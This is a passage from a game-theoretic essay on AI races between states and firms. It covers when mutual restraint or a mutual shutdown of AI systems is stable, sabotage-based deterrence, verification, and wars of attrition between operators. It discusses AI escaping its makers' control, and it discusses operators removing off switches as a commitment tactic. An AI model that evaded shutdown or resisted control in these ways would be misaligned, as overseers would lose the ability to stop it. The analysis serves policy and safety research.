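The interim returns can make restraint more or less stable. Abraham and colleagues show that if r is close to 1 and m is greater than n, restraint is stable, because the countries would give up a long stream of better returns by racing. If n is greater than m, a long race makes restraint less stable. Suppose r is 0.9, so that nine more rounds without AGI lie ahead on average, and racing together returns 0.2 more per round than holding back together. The left side falls to −0.8, and restraint is no longer stable. Firms that release stronger models sooner tend to earn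 more from them, so m may not be the larger number. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that repetition intensifies the competition between the United States and China, and that cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

Cooperation would also break down if the countries knew which round was last. Each would accelerate in that round, since the other could not retaliate afterwards. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that real people don't reason this way until the last few rounds, which suggests the argument assumes too much about what players know of each other's rationality.

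Laboratory experiments support the idea that people cooperate more when the future matters. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), subjects played prisoner's dilemmas for money. They cooperated 9 percent of the time in games played once and 38 percent when each round had a three-quarters chance of leading to another. They cooperated less in games with a fixed number of rounds than in open-ended games of the same expected length, so the number of rounds alone doesn't explain the effect.

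But it takes practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects and estimated how often people cooperate in the opening round, for one typical set of payoffs:

| Chance of another round | First game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round, while people who have played fourteen earlier games respond strongly. Governments have some practice from other arms races, but they won't be able to repeat this one that many times. Dal Bó and Fréchette also stress that most subjects may fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium.

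### Assumptions that settle the game in advance

RAND's payoffs can't produce chicken for any values of A, B and x as long as c is positive. In chicken, a country whose rival accelerates would rather hold back. Here the full c applies as soon as either country accelerates, so a second accelerating country adds no danger and has nothing to gain from restraint. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken in an appendix and set it aside as unrealistic, since it would need odd conditions such as a negative c. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

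The game becomes chicken if the cost stays at 1 when one country accelerates but rises to 3 when both do. Accelerating alone still brings 6.6 and holding back alone still brings 3.4, but a mutual race now brings 3, so a country does better to hold back if its rival accelerates. Whether the real race resembles chicken depends on how much danger the second racer adds, which the model fixes by assumption.

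In Gan's model, the danger grows when a second racer joins, so the threat to retaliate can fail. One version uses the catastrophe risks from Gan's own simulation, which are about 2 percent with a three-year pause and 80 percent in a race from the start. In that version, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a follower's secret advance, and no amount of monitoring deters a follower that knows this. The leader's threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough.

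Abraham and colleagues name other limits. Their model treats the two countries as identical, though a real country might value winning more or be better at pushing the risk onto others. It also assumes that both hold the same beliefs. If one government put c at 1 and the other at 3, both would accelerate, so persuading only one of them of the danger is not enough. In the same way, a single operator with a dominant reason to run prevents a mutual shutdown.

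The two countries also choose at the same moment, and whether taking turns would help depends on the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that taking turns solves a stag hunt, since a hunter who sees the other waiting for the stag will wait too. With c at 3, a country could openly stay on baseline and expect its rival to follow. With c at 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and taking turns wouldn't solve it because the rival would see the restraint and accelerate.

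### From accelerating to keeping a system running

Reading "accelerate" as "keep running" and "baseline" as "switch off" applies RAND's model to shutdown, but this keeps only the rivalry and leaves out the value of the system. In RAND's model the two prizes add up to the same total whichever paths the countries take, so racing only changes the odds of which country gets which prize. In the shutdown payoffs, this means setting v, the value of running, to 0 and a, the advantage that passes to a rival, to 1.6, with both harms equal to c. An operator that switches off a working system also loses the value of running it.

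That can change the game. When c = 3, mutual restraint in development is self-enforcing. But if the same countries have systems in use worth 2 to each of them, the private stake in running is 3.6, which exceeds the harm of 3, so switching off is a prisoner's dilemma. If the systems are worth 4, both countries prefer that both run, and there is nothing to enforce. Two governments could therefore sincerely keep an agreement to slow development and refuse, for equally good reasons, to switch off systems already in use.

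Gan's detection figure shifts in the same direction. In that example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, of which 0.6 is development spending it saves by pausing. Switching off a system in use saves some running costs but also loses revenue and services. If the savings and losses cancelled out, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 32 to 59 percent.

The harm differs too. In RAND's model, the harm c occurs only when AGI arrives. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using an existing one, which builds up month by month. In the baseline scenario, each accounts for half the total. A pause in development ends the danger from training, but the danger from use continues until the AI is switched off, falling only as safety research progresses.

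Retaliation, however, is quicker with shutdown. A country that discovers a rival's secret training run may already be months behind, whereas an operator can often restart its system within a day. In the shutdown example where running alone brings 3 and both running brings −2, grim trigger can keep both systems off if the chance of another round exceeds 60 percent. If rounds last a few days, that chance is close to 100 percent, unless running alone for that long could be decisive. Firms that watch each other's products and adjust continually are in a similar position.

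Enforcement depends on seeing what the rival does, and a running system can be easier or harder to police than a training project. If a company switches off a public chatbot, millions of users notice within minutes. A military planning system, or a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, has no public users to notice. Such a system may also need far fewer chips to run than it took to train, and inspectors are most likely to miss small sites.

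## The Manhattan Trap argument: mutual shutdown as an assurance game

Whether rivals need penalties depends on what a side would gain by racing while the other holds back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state racing to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) while its rival holds back would end up worse off than if it held back too. Their title refers to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

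Katzke and Futerman start from two premises that advocates of such a programme rely on. One is that the first state to build superintelligence could defeat any other, including nuclear powers. The other is that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these premises, but argue that anyone who accepts them should not want to race.

### What the winner would risk

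The race could start a war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the American project succeeded. China might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but a project that large is hard to hide. China might also decide not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to put much effort into safety.

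A state that finished first might also lose control of the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman give two reasons for this risk, though they don't estimate how likely it is. A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower its maker. And a decisive lead requires capabilities to rise too fast for rivals to keep up, which leaves little time to work out how to control them.

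Even an obedient system would give the company, official or agency controlling it the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive winning the race. This seems a weaker reason for restraint than the other two, since the people who decide whether to race may expect to control the system themselves.

Their payoffs, which are illustrative, put these dangers into an assurance game (they call it a trust dilemma):

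| Payoff to one state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The printed table swaps the 0 and the 2. That would make holding back best whatever the rival did, which is not the game the text describes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) arrive at the same order of preferences in *Against racing to AGI*.

Katzke and Futerman claim that both states would prefer a world without the race and that mutual restraint is self-enforcing, because a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. They conclude that even monitoring that is far from perfect could be enough. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do so.

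In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. So it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Adding the risk of war to the 10 percent would lower that threshold, but the gap between 90 percent and the earlier 11 percent shows how much the threshold depends on the payoffs.

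### The chance of catastrophe at which racing stops paying

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Papenhausen (2026) derives the point at which one game turns into the other. The post is a response to two advocates of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too tempting. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. On this view, a side that holds back can't retaliate, and Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

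Let q be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and D the size of the resulting loss to each side. If the builder keeps control, it gains W and the other side loses L. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system affects the payoffs.

| Payoff to one side | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −(1 − q)L − qD |
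| Build | (1 − q)W − qD | (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD |

Building against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means q must be less than W/(W + D). If q is above that threshold, the game is an assurance game. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 percent if D is nine times W, and to 1 percent if D is 99 times W.

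The test resembles RAND's, which compares the gain from speed with a shared loss. RAND subtracts the loss and leaves the prize intact, whereas here a catastrophe also destroys the prize.

L does not appear in the threshold because a side can't lose a race to a rival that isn't racing. So however much Ash fears being dominated, that fear can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Papenhausen rightly notes this in a footnote, but doesn't address how the fear affects a side that is unsure what its rival will do.

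Suppose a side thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then the better choice if

p × [qD − (1 − q)W] > (1 − p) × (1 − q)(W + L)/2

The left side is the expected loss from building when the rival holds back. The right side is the expected loss from holding back when the rival builds, and it grows with L. The next table sets D at nine times W and compares two cases. In the first, losing is as bad as winning is good, and in the second, losing is as bad as the catastrophe.

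| Chance of catastrophe (q) | Trust needed if L = W | Trust needed if L = D |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Just above the threshold, the game is technically an assurance game, but a side would shut down its AI only if it were nearly certain that the other would too. Aschenbrenner and Ash may therefore be wrong about which game this is and still be right that the two sides will race.

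The table also shows that Katzke and Futerman are only partly right that a state needs less trust as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. It needs less if the gap widens because building has become more dangerous, but more if the gap widens because losing has become worse. With W at 1 and q at 20 percent, raising L from 1 to 9 lowers the payoff from a mutual race from −1.8 to −5 and raises the trust needed from 44 to 80 percent. Katzke and Futerman assume that the loser ends up at the winner's mercy, so restraint in their assurance game requires a lot of trust.

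### Whose estimate counts

Each side acts on its own estimates of q, W and D. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state's security depends only on its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The reasoning is that defeat by a rival looks immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. In Papenhausen's terms, such a government sets D at zero, so no probability of catastrophe, however high, would stop it.

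W is no easier to estimate. A commenter on Papenhausen's post observed that getting superintelligence soon might determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. A person who believes that might put W close to D, and the threshold close to 50 percent. Papenhausen replied that heads of AI companies may well think this way but people in government generally do not.

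Papenhausen argues that the people in charge already take the danger seriously enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind "probably non-negligible". These estimates are weaker evidence than they look, because none comes with a value for D or W and a chief executive can believe that other firms are the dangerous ones. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent for a rival's system and 5 percent for their own still gains by building alone when D is nine times W.

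The fact that companies are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest, either. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can be going as fast as they can even when speed isn't clearly good for them, even from a selfish point of view.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that mistaken beliefs could keep the race a prisoner's dilemma permanently. Overfishing starts as one too, but as the fish visibly run out, cheating brings less each year until restraint is plainly the better choice. A lead in AI, by contrast, grows over time, the race may have only one round, and rivals can't see a failure of control inside each other's laboratories. The race can remain a prisoner's dilemma even if the prize isn't real, as long as the people deciding believe in it. Even so, according to the essay, the game would move toward an assurance game if evidence convinced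 both sides that a racer is likely to lose control.

As in RAND's model, convincing one side is not enough, and convincing both may fail if neither knows that the other is convinced. Suppose both put q at 20 percent and regard losing as no better than catastrophe, so that each needs 80 percent trust. If each thinks there is a one in four chance that the other is an optimist who will build regardless, its trust can't exceed 75 percent. Both then build, though both would have kept an agreement. Privately telling one side that the other is not an optimist would not fix this, because it still wouldn't know what the other believed about it. An open demonstration that AI systems escape control would help more, since each side would see the other watching.

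### Why both may keep racing anyway

In Papenhausen's model, if one side builds, the other does better to build too, as long as q is below 1. Mutual building therefore remains an equilibrium however dangerous it gets. Gan finds the same for racing between two countries, even though both could gain from a verified pause. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms and find that above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

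Papenhausen's result depends on the assumption, shared with RAND's model, that a second builder adds no danger. In a reply to a commenter, Papenhausen notes that if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, then over the upper part of the range of q, holding back would be best whatever the rival did. For example, if q is 20 percent, D is nine times W, L equals W, and the two systems fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 36 percent. A side whose rival builds then does better by holding back (−2.6W) than by building (−3.2W). But if losing is as bad as the catastrophe, it still does better by building.

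Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by letting two firms see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, racing and pacing are both equilibria when it is moderate, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high. A firm can pause on its own and count on its rival's interest in avoiding disaster, which it could not do if each firm chose only once, without seeing the other's choice.

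Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing in this model. Secrecy works against pacing, because a firm whose progress becomes visible only after a delay can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. This is a realistic worry, since AI companies use models internally before releasing them. The model is also relevant to switching AI off, because AI that has outrun safety research continues to create risk during a pause until the research catches up.

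### The case that nobody can rationally pause

Although the essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* treats the danger as serious, it concludes that pausing is "robustly dominated". Its argument begins with the problem that weakens retaliation in RAND's model, which is that there may be no later round. A side whose AI passes a certain level could then improve it faster than anyone could follow. That side could also pass the level in secret, because its project might look exactly like ordinary or safety research until then.

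The point about later rounds matters only if passing the level first is worth more than the status quo. In an assurance game it isn't, so restraint can be an equilibrium even in a game played once. A commenter objected in much the same way that if the AI itself may end up the winner, a country that cheats loses too and has no reason to cheat. The author conceded that the model assumes winning has positive value and that this risk makes winning a lottery, but thought the risk made agreement harder because inspectors couldn't tell computing power used for safety research from computing power used to cheat.

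Finally, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a government with no idea of the odds should build, because building limits its greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between what it got and the best it could have got. In the essay's comparison, a government that paused while a rival secretly won would have enormous regret, while one that cheated and got caught would face sanctions or military strikes, and its regret would be limited.

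This comparison leaves out the regret of building a system that escapes, which is D if the rival held back. The regret of holding back while the rival builds a system that obeys it is at most W + L, the difference between losing and winning. So the rule favours building only when W + L exceeds D. If D is nine times W, the rule favours holding back when L equals W and building when L equals D. The essay's conclusion therefore holds only if losing to a rival is about as bad as the catastrophe. Even then, holding back is not dominated in the strict sense, because it is still better against a rival that holds back.

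As a remedy, the author tentatively proposes that the United States and China develop AI jointly. That would reduce L, and therefore the trust each side needs.

### What inspectors would have to show

In an assurance game, verification matters more than punishment, and it can be imperfect. Suppose an operator will stop only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival has stopped, and it starts out 60 percent sure. It uses an inspection that always clears a rival that has stopped but misses half of those that haven't. A clean report then raises its confidence to 75 percent, which is not enough. If the inspection misses only a quarter, a clean report raises its confidence to 86 percent, and the operator stops. Signals that involve a sacrifice, such as stopping first, can also raise trust.

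Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, has argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman reply that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of such a conflict may be enough to enforce a treaty. They also suggest that one state could credibly promise to hold back if the other does. A credible promise would work in an assurance game, but a public statement alone is not very credible when survival is at stake.

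Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and when neither the armed forces nor the economy is built around it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. Gan's estimates of the cost of monitoring cover only the resources it uses, not the risk of exposing secrets, so they may understate its drawbacks.

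AI systems already in use meet neither condition. The same model may write software for a bank and plan operations for an army, and both may rely on it daily. Katzke and Futerman expect control of AI in general to fail for this reason, so their optimism about verification does not extend to switching off systems in use.

Papenhausen's model, like RAND's, leaves out the value of a system already in use, and adding it can change the game. If a running system is worth v to its operator until a catastrophe, the threshold rises to (v + W)/(v + W + D). With D at nine times W, and both v and L equal to W, the threshold rises from 10 to 18 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent, both operators prefer having both systems on to having both off. Between 10 and 18 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspection alone will not keep the systems off. At 15 percent, an operator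 gains 0.35W by running alone, and only a larger expected penalty would deter it.

A halt that is easy to reverse requires less trust, as long as a rival could not gain a decisive advantage by running its AI alone for a few days. But it is harder to inspect, because the rival can restart at any time and inspectors would have to watch continuously. Removing the chips from a data centre would keep inspection findings valid for longer, but it would also leave an operator unable to respond for weeks if its rival cheated, so the operator would need more trust before agreeing.

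## Threatened sabotage of AI projects: chicken and waiting for the rival to stop first

A state that cannot inspect a rival's AI project and does not trust the rival to stop may threaten to disable the project. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on this threat in their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

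Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They start from the same premise as Katzke and Futerman, that a state with superintelligence could defeat even nuclear powers, so rivals would treat a project to build it as a threat to their survival. The most plausible way to get such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help, and this is also a plausible way to lose control. Projects on that scale need large, visible data centres and fragile supply chains, so a capable rival could disrupt them. They conclude that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone advises it.

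The proposal is meant to make those threats more orderly. States would discuss which activities cross a line, respond in graduated steps, open their data centres to some inspection, and build them far from cities. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which comes after an attack, sabotage would come before a project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope the arrangement would last for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

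### Which game the threat creates

For a state deciding whether to make a bid for superintelligence, the threat resembles the penalties in RAND's model. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, running alone brings 3 more than mutual restraint. Let s be the chance that sabotage defeats the bid, and X what the state loses by bidding and failing, compared with never having tried. A bid then brings 3(1 − s) − Xs on average, so the threat deters it only if s is greater than 3/(3 + X):

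| Loss from a failed bid (X) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | Even 100% only makes the state indifferent |
| 1 | More than 75% |
| 3 | More than 50% |
| 12 | More than 20% |

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised the case where X is 0 as an objection to the proposal. Halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way, so it might as well try to finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that tries would have to spend on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. By ignoring the warnings, it would also reveal its intentions and invite harsher steps. They add that the threat could be useful even if it failed to stop the project, because it could push the state toward less risky methods.

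This answer makes X larger, but mostly by adding punishment to the loss of the project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that it will suffer even if the attempt succeeds. MIRI thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project, so the threat would have to extend to other targets, which is more likely to lead to war. In two tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI at a slower pace. According to the essay, sabotage had not yet been seen to halt development, though a few exercises are not much evidence.

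Once a bid is under way, the rival has to decide whether to carry out its threat. Suppose the rival would lose 50 if dominated, and each side would lose 100 in a war. If sabotage would work but has a 20 percent chance of starting a war, the rival's expected loss from sabotage is 20, so it prefers sabotage to being dominated. As in ordinary deterrence, the threat is believable and gives the state making the bid good reason to stop.

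If the only effective attack has a 70 percent chance of starting a war, its expected loss is 70, and the rival would rather be dominated than attack. The state it threatens would still rather stop than be attacked. Each side therefore wants to convince the other that it will not back down, as in chicken. Better security for AI projects can turn deterrence into chicken. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if the projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

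A state that would rather be dominated than fight cannot convincingly threaten to start a war. But it can convincingly threaten an action that might lead to war, as long as the chance of war is below 50 percent. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." Brinkmanship means raising this shared risk step by step until one side gives way.

The side that can tolerate more risk has the advantage, and here that appears to be the defender. If the state making the bid would gain 10 by succeeding and lose nothing by stopping, it should accept at most a 9 percent chance of war, compared with the defender's 50 percent. But if it believes that stopping would leave it at its rival's mercy, a loss of 50, it should accept up to about 55 percent. The proposal is for two states that are both developing AI, and each may see itself as the defender. In that case neither has a clear advantage,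 and the risk of war could rise a lot before either gives in.

Another way to win at chicken is commitment, which means removing one's own ability to back down. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view, leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. A state could make its response to a rival's project automatic, or an operator could make its own system very hard to switch off. Commitment works only if the other side sees it in time, and if both sides commit at once, neither can back down to prevent a crash. The tactic also gives an operator in a standoff a reason to remove the off switch it would need in an emergency.

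States must also decide whether to attack first, and that decision is an assurance game. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, explains that a state that expects sabotage may strike first, and that its rival knows this. Suppose a state gets 0 if neither attacks, −10 if only its rival does, −4 if it alone attacks, and −7 if both do. It should hold off as long as it puts the chance of its rival attacking below 57 percent. If sabotage became easier, so that a state attacking alone got −1 instead of −4, that threshold would fall to 25 percent. Sabotage that is easy and hard to detect therefore makes the deterrent threat more believable, but it also means that a smaller perceived chance of attack is enough to justify striking first.

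### Triggers, false alarms and escalation

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage needs clear red lines that rivals can monitor, and a state that is visibly able and willing to act. It also needs AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but open enough that rival states can observe and disrupt them.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this would leave little time to respond. Automation also increases gradually, so a state could move toward the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. An earlier line would have to cover a lot of ordinary commercial work, because a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research.

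Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections would let states enforce an earlier line if they needed one. They also deny that deterrence requires precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. The comparison is not very convincing, because a state knows when it is attacking a power grid, but an AI company could unknowingly cross a vague line by automating slightly more of its research than it did last month.

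Even a clear line is of little use if rivals cannot see when someone crosses it. Arnold points out that chips and data centres are imperfect measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A state that watched only hardware could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. It could also mistake a large chip purchase meant only to expand cloud computing for a bid for superintelligence. More spying would help, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the work too, which gives the rival reason to hide more.

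The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare real bids are. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making a bid, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90 percent of real bids but also raise an alarm in 10 percent of cases without one. An alarm is then right only 32 percent of the time. If the state expects to lose 20 by attacking and 50 by being dominated, it should attack only if it is more than 40 percent sure, so it should wait. A state that fears domination more will act on weaker evidence. If it expects to lose 100 by being dominated, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and it should attack when an alarm is raised, even though about two in three alarms are false.

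Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that without their proposal, states would get the same false alarms and have no agreed way to respond. This is a good argument for agreeing on some steps, but it doesn't show that today's intelligence is reliable enough to base an attack on. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

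*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a post by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, adds that, unlike in nuclear deterrence, the source of an attack may be hard to identify and the victim may be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who did it. They seem right about the project, but the victim may still blame the wrong state. Anonymity also makes the sabotage itself harder to deter. Karl Mueller notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that a threat to punish attackers loses force when attacks can stay covert.

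Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AGI would let any state escape nuclear retaliation, since nobody could test a disarming first strike and the defender would have many ways to frustrate it. If so, the harm from losing might be 10 instead of 50, and an attack with an expected harm of 20 would not be worthwhile even if the alarm were certainly right. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and even a false belief could start a war.

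Other researchers at RAND would therefore lower the stakes instead of organising the threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. A state that expects to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do has less reason to attack early, and the rival has less to gain by developing that AI first.

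The sabotage proposal concerns the development of stronger AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to learn to spare data centres that only serve consumers, but Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could quickly and accurately tell these from data centres developing stronger AI. Using the threat to make a rival switch off a system already in use would be harder still. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages someone from starting, from compellence, which forces someone to stop. Compellence requires the target to publicly give up something it already has, and the side making the threat has to set a deadline and enforce it.

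### How long each side waits

Operators of running systems can play chicken without threatening anyone, by waiting for each other to stop. In the mixed equilibrium of the first section's chicken example, each side keeps running with probability 2/3, so both run 4/9 of the time. Each gets −2.7 on average, though both could have had 0.

In that calculation, each operator chooses only once. In practice, an operator can keep its system on for another week and see whether the other gives in. The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed contests of this kind in 1974 to explain how long animals keep up a display before one retreats. Game theorists call the model a war of attrition.

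This illustrative version for two AI operators uses invented figures. While both systems run, a catastrophe that would hit both operators has a constant chance h of happening each month. The danger ends as soon as either operator stops. Neither operator discounts the future, and each earns as much per month during the standoff as it would after conceding, so the only drawback of waiting is the risk of catastrophe. Let w be the prize for outlasting the rival and L the loss from a catastrophe, both compared with conceding.

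Suppose the rival has a chance c of conceding each month. Waiting a little longer then brings an expected gain of cw and an expected loss of hL, in proportion to the time waited. If the gain were larger, the operator would never concede, and if the loss were larger, it would concede at once. It is willing to stop at an unpredictable moment only if the two are equal, so in the symmetric equilibrium

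c = hL/w

The standoff can end with a catastrophe, at rate h, or with a concession by either side, each at rate hL/w. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is

h / (h + 2hL/w) = w / (w + 2L)

In the example of chicken, w is 8, the difference between running alone (4) and being off alone (−4). If L is 36, the chance of a catastrophe before anyone stops is 8/80, or 10 percent. The hazard rate, h, cancels out:

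| Monthly chance of catastrophe | Monthly chance that each side concedes | Average length of standoff | Chance of ending in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 5 months | 10% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 10 months | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 100 months | 10% |

Making it safer for both systems to run does not make the standoff as a whole any safer, because both operators respond by holding out longer. The expected loss from waiting also cancels the expected gain from winning. Each operator has a 45 percent chance of gaining 8 and a 10 percent chance of losing 36, so on average it gains nothing and does no better than if it had conceded on the first day.

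A worse catastrophe is less likely, but the expected loss from it does not fall. If L rises from 36 to 360, the chance of catastrophe drops to about 1 percent, while the expected loss to each operator rises slightly, from 3.6 to 4. The calculation includes only the operators' own losses, so if most of the harm would fall on other people and L is just 4, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent.

The hazard no longer cancels out if the operators make money while they wait. Suppose each earns 0.1 more per month during the standoff than it would after conceding. With a monthly hazard of 1 percent, the chance of catastrophe rises from 10 to 13 percent. The chance is 20 percent if the hazard is 0.5 percent, and 60 percent if the hazard is 0.3 percent. Below about 0.28 percent, neither operator ever concedes, even though the risk keeps adding up, because each expects to earn more before the catastrophe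 than it will lose in it. This is a particular problem for systems in use, which bring in revenue every month.

### Late closures of American cinemas

American cinemas in the 1950s faced a similar choice, though without the risk of catastrophe. They were losing audiences to television, and a cinema with one screen could not shrink, so it had to either stay open or close. If it closed, its local rivals gained customers, which gave each cinema a reason to wait for another to close first. In *Estimating a War of Attrition*, Takahashi (2015) found that such strategic behaviour delayed closures by an average of 2.7 years.

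In the 2013 working paper, Takahashi used data on 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 counties from 1949 to 1955, when 1,836 of the cinemas closed. He used counties with only one cinema to measure how quickly television drove cinemas out of business when there was no rival to outlast. He then fitted a model in which each owner knew their own costs but not their rivals'. As in the AI example, an owner about to close weighs the cost of staying open a little longer against the chance that a rival will close first.

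To measure the delay, Takahashi compared the closing dates in this model with those in two imaginary markets. In one, a planner chose the dates to maximise the cinemas' combined profits. In the other, owners decided for themselves but knew each other's costs, so none stayed open at a loss in the hope of outlasting a rival.

Only 3.7 percent of the delay, about five weeks, came from owners who stayed open at a loss because they did not know their rivals' costs. The other 96.3 percent came from cinemas that their owners still found worth keeping open, although closing them would have raised the cinemas' combined profits. Most of the delay was therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a war of attrition, because the owners were ignoring their effect on other cinemas, not waiting for a rival to give in.

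The waiting was short partly because demand kept falling, which increased the monthly losses and reduced the profit from surviving. When Takahashi simulated the same markets with constant demand, the delay caused by private information in counties with two cinemas rose from 0.15 to 1.84 years. Demand for AI is growing, so operators might wait longer than cinema owners did. But if the danger increased as the systems became more capable, it would shorten the wait, as falling demand did for cinema owners. The estimates depend heavily on the model, because Takahashi could observe when a cinema closed but not why its owner had waited.

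### Who gives way first

The 10 percent chance of catastrophe assumes that neither operator has any reason to expect the other to give way first. The same model also has equilibria in which one operator always holds out and the other concedes immediately, so there is no period of shared danger. Differences between the two might settle which of them concedes, but the mixed equilibrium probably doesn't match how real operators would respond to those differences. If one operator would lose 36 in a catastrophe and the other 72, the one with less to lose concedes twice as often, because otherwise the one with more to lose would not be willing to stay in the contest.

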